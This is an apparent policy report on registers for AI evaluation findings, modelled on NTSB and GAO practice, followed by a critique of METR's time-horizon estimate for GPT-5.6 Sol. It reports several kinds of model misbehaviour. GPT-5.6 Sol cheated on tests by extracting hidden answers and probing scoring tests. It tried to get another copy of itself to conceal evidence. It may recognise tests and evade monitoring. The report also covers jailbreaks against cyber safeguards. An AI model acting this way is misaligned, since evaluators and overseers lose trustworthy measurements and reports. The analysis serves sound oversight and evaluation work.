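| Not known | A fix exists, but the evaluator has not been able to check it | NTSB: Open, Response Received | GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards |

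NTSB's "Response Received" status roughly fits UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5. In both cases, the recipient has answered, but nobody with authority has confirmed that the answer is good enough. But NTSB uses the status when its Board members have not yet approved the staff's evaluation of a reply, whereas UK AISI could not complete its evaluation.

GPT-5.6 appears in the table twice, as "partly mitigated" to describe the evidence and as "risk accepted" to record the company's decision. OpenAI had reduced the risk and then launched the model knowing that UK AISI expected more jailbreaks. An official who read only "risk accepted" might think OpenAI had done nothing, while "partly mitigated" alone would not show that it had decided to go ahead. A register therefore needs separate fields for the decision and the mitigation status.

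Restricting a release is also a decision, and it can accompany any status. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, then planned to offer the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers. OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. The restriction limits who can misuse those abilities, but it does not show how well the safeguards would stop someone with access.

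NTSB's vocabulary is particularly useful for recording disagreement. If a recipient rejects a recommendation and convinces the Board, the Board records it as "Reconsidered". If the recipient refuses without convincing the Board, and more discussion would be pointless, the Board closes the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action". Both files are closed, but the Board still thinks there is a problem only in the second case. If CAISI recorded a developer's refusal to fix a filter only as "risk accepted", the President could not tell whether CAISI agreed.

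The word "resolved" is best avoided because it can be misread. American inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, use it when an agency has agreed to act, even if it has not finished. Ukraine Oversight's *Recommendations Tracker* therefore lists some recommendations as "open and resolved". In Biden's memorandum, "resolve" meant removing a problem altogether, so an auditor and a national security adviser could reach opposite conclusions from the same sentence about Larch's filter.

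The label "closed" can also mislead, because a recommendation can be closed without being implemented. Of 3,099 recommendations that GAO made to the Defense Department in fiscal years 2001 to 2008, 2,258 were closed by September 2009. The department had implemented 1,878 of these, but the rest, about one in six, were closed without being implemented. In July 2019, NTSB announced that it had closed eight recommendations (NTSB 2019). In one case the recipient had taken unacceptable action, and another recommendation was closed only because a newer one, which was still open, had replaced it.

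### Who may close a finding

GAO and NTSB each decide when to close the recommendations they make. Doing so does not require the power to force a repair. Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* points out that GAO and the inspectors general cannot compel agencies to act. GAO has more than 5,000 open recommendations. CAISI and UK AISI could similarly let a developer decide how to respond to a finding but set the finding's status themselves.

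An agency has 180 days to tell Congress and GAO in writing what it has done or plans to do about a recommendation. GAO treats this statement only as a starting point, according to its *Agency Protocols*. Its staff collect supporting documents, talk to officials and verify that the agency is acting and, as far as possible, that the action is achieving the desired result. If they report a recommendation as implemented, a senior executive and GAO's quality office review that conclusion.

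GAO can also close a recommendation when an agency has met its intent without following its exact wording. This flexibility is sensible, but it means that a recommendation for a formal requirement can be marked "implemented" without one, as happened with the nuclear laboratories' annual reviews. An AI register could allow the same flexibility if the entry recorded what the developer had done.

The NTSB requires completed action before it closes a recommendation as acceptable, but it does not always require a test of the result. In September 2022, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a missing part had allowed a flight control to come apart. In April 2026, the NTSB closed three of its recommendations after the manufacturer clarified its maintenance manual, told mechanics to replace the part whenever they disassembled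 the assembly, and warned operators about unapproved components. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes these changes in detail but does not describe any check that mechanics were following the new instructions.

An AI evaluator can set a higher standard because it can often repeat an attack within days. It should close a finding as fixed only after its own staff, or testers independent of the developer, have attacked the version that users will get. A second person at the evaluator should approve the closure, since the tester who helped the developer with the repair may be too ready to believe it worked.

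AI evaluators also need a faster schedule. The NTSB usually takes several years to close a recommendation, and GAO's *Recommendations* reports that about 75% of the agency's recommendations are implemented within four years. Many AI models would be obsolete by then. An evaluator could ask for a reply within two weeks and review serious open findings every month.

### What thirty failed attacks show

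Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Larch strengthens its filter after one attack in ten got through. CAISI's testers repeat their attack on the simulated water utility 30 times, and every attempt fails. The developer asks CAISI to record the finding as fixed.

If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the testers set this chance equal to 5%:

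(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The true success rate could therefore be as high as 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of 10%. The Wilson interval's upper limit is about 11%, mainly because the interval allows for error in both directions.

A real attacker can keep trying, and if the true rate were 9.5%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, the testers would need 299 failed attempts in a row. This may be practical for an automated attack but not for one that takes an expert six hours each time.

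Repeating the same attack more times would not remove the larger uncertainty, which is that attackers change their methods. Suppose CAISI gives its testers two days to adapt the attack to the new filter, and 4 of their next 20 attempts succeed. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 8% to 42%. The first retest showed that the filter blocked the old attack most of the time and perhaps always, but the second showed that the weakness was still there, so "fixed and retested" would be the wrong status.

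OpenAI's own retest of GPT-5.6 has both problems. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak had succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and after further work on the safeguards it succeeded on none. OpenAI reports this as 0% without the number of tasks beside it. No successes in 30 independent attempts would allow a true rate of up to 9.5%, while none in 1,000 would allow up to 0.3%. The retest also used a jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about, and UK AISI's testers kept finding new ones.

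OpenAI also found that the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak when nothing blocked it, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. An attacker who got past the safeguards would therefore have had almost all of the model's ability, so even a small remaining success rate could matter.

### One entry in the register

After both retests, CAISI's entry for Larch might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
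|---|---|
| Finding | Larch broke into a simulated water utility in 8 of 10 attempts, with standard hacking tools and no active defenders |
| Severity | High: success could interrupt water supplies |
| Owner | Developer's head of safeguards for the repair; CAISI's deputy director for follow-up |
| Decision and reason | Developer strengthened the filter and kept Larch on sale, because customers use it to find flaws in their own systems |
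| Date | Found 3 March; decision 17 March; next review 30 April |
| Retest | By CAISI on the public version, 24 to 30 March: old attack 0 of 30, adapted attack 4 of 20 |
| Residual risk | Skilled attackers can probably still get through; nobody has tested longer campaigns |
| Status | Partly mitigated |

A senior official can read this in a minute. It gives the decision and the reason for it, so the official can ask whether the benefit to customers justifies the remaining risk. It also gives a date on which someone must review the decision. The nuclear laboratories keep significant finding investigations in their reports while the investigations are active, and the Pentagon's testers mark repeated recommendations, but neither practice guarantees that a report will include the decision, the reason and a review date.

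A later tester would also need the full test conditions from the technical record, because a retest with better tools could bypass unchanged safeguards more often. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that outside assessments disclose these conditions and how the testers checked their results.

Severity is the field most open to argument. CAISI first misjudged the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and developers will often rate a weakness as less serious than the tester does. The register should keep earlier ratings and the reasons for changing them. If the developer disagrees, the entry can include its view, much as GAO prints agencies' written comments in its reports.

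### Objections to keeping a register

The evaluator would still depend partly on what the company reports about its own repair. GAO can verify an agency's claims because Congress has given it broad legal rights to see records, including classified and proprietary ones. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable rights over AI companies. They can test the public version of a model, but they may need the developer's help to study its safeguards properly or to attack them without being banned.

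The companies have nevertheless published some unfavourable results, including both of UK AISI's findings on the GPT-5 models of 2026. Their accounts are useful evidence that they made a fix, but much weaker evidence that it worked. If a developer reports a fix and does not let the evaluator test it, the status should stay "not known", with the reason beside it. A developer that does not want ministers to see several such entries could change them by giving the evaluator access.

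An evaluator may also have to reopen a closed finding when the developer releases a new version of the model. Retraining may weaken a refusal, or a new product may send requests around an old filter. For Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests to check that its safeguards still covered jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good signs, but regression tests can only detect known weaknesses that have returned.

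Each closure should therefore apply to a particular version of both the model and its safeguards. When the developer releases a new version, the finding would return to "not known" until someone retests it. Retesting could overwhelm a small evaluator if developers update their safeguards every week. The evaluator could run automated retests after minor updates and reserve its experts for major releases and the most severe findings. If the developer withdraws a model completely, the evaluator can use the NTSB's "No Longer Applicable" status, though not for open-weight models.

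The most serious objection to the register is that a list of open weaknesses in the most capable models would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. The register should therefore describe weaknesses in general terms and leave instructions for reproducing them in the technical record, since an official deciding whether a water company may use Larch does not need to know how to defeat its filter.

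GAO similarly gives classified reports only to people with the right clearance and a need to know, but generally publishes their unclassified titles. The title of an AI report could help attackers if it revealed that a particular model had an unrepaired jailbreak, so the evaluator could instead publish totals, including how long findings had been open. Inspectors general already report to Congress every six months on significant recommendations that agencies have not completed, and the same interval would give developers time to repair most weaknesses before they appeared in a public total.

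## Judging the methods: METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

The findings in a register depend on the tests behind them, and testers sometimes conclude that a test did not work. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave three estimates of the same ability, the highest more than 20 times the lowest, and wrote that none was a robust measurement. METR is a private evaluator in Berkeley, California, and does not report to a president or minister, but government testers face the same problems, and METR explained them unusually openly.

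### How the time horizon works

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. The time horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes sooner than a person would.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take one hour and four hours, for example, the geometric mean is two hours. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

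p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%) and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Using this curve means assuming that success depends on the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

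GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks near that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The assumption about logarithms is also only roughly right. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without it. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

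### Three estimates from the same runs

GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task does not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used for scoring. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (the software that gives a model tools and returns the results of its actions).

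The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

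An invented example shows how a few disputed runs can have such a large effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks without cheating. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 10, fails in five and succeeds by cheating in five.

If the testers count the cheating as failure, the model succeeds on half of the 16-hour tasks, so its horizon is 16 hours. If they discard those runs, it succeeds in 10 of 15, and a curve through its success rates on one-hour and 16-hour tasks crosses 50% at about 57 hours. If they count the cheating as success, it succeeds in 15 of 20, so its odds of success fall by a factor of three, from 9 to 1 on one-hour tasks to 3 to 1 on 16-hour tasks. At that rate, the odds become even after another sixteenfold increase in length, which puts the horizon at 256 hours, although nobody has tested the model on tasks longer than 16 hours.

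METR rejected its actual estimates for similar reasons. The result depended heavily on how well METR detected cheating and how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes gave a figure far outside the range in which METR trusts its test. METR also thought the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

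The standard method, which gives the estimate of 11.3 hours, counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. This understates the model's ability if it could have completed the task honestly. If the testers miss some of the cheating, they count those runs as successes and overstate its ability. The interval of 5 to 40 hours allows for chance in the selection of tasks and in the runs, but not for either of these errors.

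Even so, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not believe that it could fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment was reasonable, but an official should know that it did not come from the test METR had set out to run.

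### A shortage of long tasks

Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, to place the model's ability between them. By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do.

In January, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the whole suite take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

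The intervals have widened as models have approached this limit. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was about five times the lower. For Opus 4.6, released three months later, METR estimated 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and the upper end was 13 times the lower.

METR knew about the problem before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", meaning that few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models. In March, METR (2026) wrote that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had affected older models less. In May, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.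 Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that limit, and the interval for the lowest extends well past it.

### Does the test fit the risk and the model?

The GPT-5.6 Sol case suggests six questions that a statement on adequacy should address. Does the test measure the risk? Is it hard enough to measure the model's ability? Is the scoring sound? Was elicitation strong enough? Did the model behave differently because it recognized that it was being tested? Can others repeat the result?

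METR drew a conclusion about the automation of AI research, but most of its tasks are well-specified technical work with answers a computer can check, while researchers also have to decide what is worth doing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that the results are almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers or cause a catastrophe. He also objects that METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans come from a very small and biased sample.

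OpenAI's internal data support part of Witkin's argument. Its *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used this kind of company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

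Part of the gap may come from how METR measures time. Its human testers are new to each project, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an experienced OpenAI employee two. This would make METR's horizons longer than OpenAI's for the same ability. Familiarity with the project probably does not explain the whole gap, because real research also involves unclear goals and results that are hard to score.

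METR has begun to test work of that kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents an updated evaluation with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report by MIT Technology Review.

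The official would also need to know what time horizon would be dangerous. OpenAI doesn't define its critical threshold for self-improving AI in hours, so nobody can calculate the margin between the model's time horizon and that threshold the way the nuclear laboratories calculate a margin for a warhead.

UK AISI, like METR, had difficulty testing a model up to its limits. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's Zero Energy network in every attempt. The institute said the models' abilities probably exceeded what it had been able to show, according to Engadget. A perfect score establishes only the minimum a model can do, so an official can't tell from it how much more the model could do.

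### Was the model scored and elicited properly?

The tasks themselves can contain errors. People had already been using METR's test to forecast the future of AI when, in its January update, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the total. Most of these had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had errors in their scoring.

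Most models' new time-horizon estimates fell within their earlier intervals, which is reassuring. But GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, though the model itself had not changed. METR attributed such shifts mainly to the revised tasks and to chance.

Differences in how often models cheat make it harder to compare them fairly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. If those two models cheated at the same rates in another automatically scored test, an evaluator who did not check for cheating would be comparing mostly legitimate results with results obtained mostly by cheating.

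NIST has started a program to test models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Unseen test data, like CAISI's private benchmarks, would prevent models from repeating memorized answers, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from searching the test environment for the answers.

METR's January update also shows that the choice of testing software can affect elicitation. METR had replaced the system it used to run its tests, so it tried five models on the same tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old one. o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes with the old system and 78 with the new. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, but it means that the new system elicited slightly weaker performance from some models.

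For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Both should have helped METR find out what the model could do. An official would also want to know how long METR spent on elicitation and whether scores were still rising when it stopped.

### Did the model recognize the test?

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. UK AISI later reported the same limitation in its tests of GPT-6 Astra's behavior. This awareness can also distort measurements of ability, because a model that recognizes a test might hide what it can do, which would make its score too low, or look for ways to manipulate the scoring.

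METR found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI and METR could detect this behavior, they would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR gave OpenAI some of the credit because the company had monitored how its staff used the model and had not trained against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Penalizing a model for what it writes there could teach it to conceal its intentions.

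METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This concern had some basis, since OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of bad behavior.

For this reason, the low cheating rate that Gray Swan found in GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to interpret. OpenAI may well have made the model more honest, but the model may instead have recognized the 25 scenarios as tests. METR wrote that conventional testing before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

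### Can others repeat the result?

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so others can check its calculations. METR treats the times people took to complete the tasks as exact and leaves out their failed attempts. In a pseudonymous blog post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined what happens when those times are treated as uncertain.

The trend held up well, as the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, correcting them would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's chart is therefore better evidence that AI is improving quickly than of what a particular model can do, which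 is what an official deciding whether to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol would need to know.

Repeating the calculation is also easier than repeating the test. Some of METR's tasks are private, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, partly with a version the public could not use. Other evaluators could test the public model after its release in July, but if their results differed from METR's, the cause might be the model version, the tasks or how they treated cheating.

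### Standards for reporting

Several organizations have proposed rules that would make evaluation reports more complete. CAISI's draft AI 800-2, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sets out voluntary practices for tests that a computer runs and scores. METR's test is largely of this type, although people also review suspicious runs. NIST wanted the practices to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible, and took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers urged CAISI to consider their findings on the reliability of AI agents.

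In AI 800-3, which is about statistics, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider set of similar questions. ExecutiveGov noted that the two can differ and need separate calculations. According to a summary by Future Ethics, evaluators often confuse them, or calculate an interval for one and report it for the other. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question, and demonstrated the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

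The distinction matters a lot when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs a model six times on each of five very long tasks. Suppose also that the model always solves a third of all such tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did with shorter ones. The standard error of the success rate is about 9 percentage points if the evaluator treats the 30 runs as independent, but about 19 if it allows for the differences between tasks. Running each task 600 times would reduce it only to about 18, because there would still be only five tasks. METR allows for this when it calculates its intervals, which is one reason they are so wide.

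In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what AI companies should disclose about dangerous-capability tests when they release a model. It began with chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, companies should explain how a test relates to a specific threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on it, and how the results support their conclusions.

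For GPT-5.6 Sol, AI 800-2 would be most useful for describing the test and AI 800-3 for calculating the uncertainty. STREAM does the most to connect a score to a danger, which is what a senior official cares about, but it was written for companies' own reports and for a different field. Evaluators using any of the three would still have to decide how to treat a run in which the model cheated.

Governments' shared guidance also omits some of the hardest parts of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI evaluators, explicitly excludes interpreting results, trying to get past safeguards, and testing AI agents. A specialist could follow it carefully and still give a minister a score without explaining what the score meant.

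### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have long had to explain uncertain conclusions to presidents. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. It assigns percentage ranges to words for likelihood, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Analysts may not state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse the two.

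Likelihood and confidence can differ widely. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing on heads. The analyst might also give a foreign leader an even chance of losing power, but with low confidence because the only source is a rumor. New information could completely change the estimate about the leader, while a few more coin tosses should hardly change the estimate about the coin.

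Using this rule, the testers of the imaginary model Rowan could have written that it was unlikely to break into a water utility, then added in a separate sentence that they had low confidence in this because they had tested Rowan for only two days without proper tools. The national security adviser would then probably have asked for more testing before letting a department buy Rowan.

METR had little confidence in its 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, although the range looks precise enough to use. A confidence interval doesn't show how far to trust the assumptions behind it, so an evaluator who includes one in a report for officials should explain that too.

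### Self-assessment and outside review

METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol was a candid assessment of its own method. The time horizon is METR's best-known work, so it had a reason to keep publishing numbers. Its staff were also best placed to examine the runs in which the model cheated. But Fithian and ErnestScribbler showed how much outsiders can add when they have the data, even without METR agreeing that there is a problem.

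METR reviewed OpenAI's model as an outside organization, but its independence was limited. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed any conclusions because of their review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

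A longer review at Anthropic shows more clearly what outsiders can contribute. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached the point of speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine this claim. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

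Anthropic may still have been right in August, because METR's estimate was for October and included newer models that Anthropic had not released. But an official who had read only the self-assessment would have thought the threshold was still some way off. METR was also suitably cautious about evidence from inside the company. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

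The public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of its founders described as proprietary. Critics have also questioned how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent enough about its evidence.

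Outside review is therefore most useful when the reviewers can see the evidence and the people being reviewed cannot control the conclusions. The testers should probably still write the first draft of an adequacy statement, because they know the most about what went wrong. For a classified government test, a reviewer with the right clearance could then check the draft against the transcripts and add a dissent that the testers are not allowed to edit.

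### A specimen statement

A statement for an official should put the adequacy of the test before the model's performance, as the Pentagon's independent tester does. METR did not express its conclusions in the terms of Directive 203, so the likelihood and confidence in this example are illustrative:

> METR could not reliably measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Its estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and it had too few long tasks to narrow the range. None of these figures is reliable enough to base decisions on. The model is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies on scores from OpenAI and on past trends. The model also showed signs of recognizing the test. Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on would raise our confidence.
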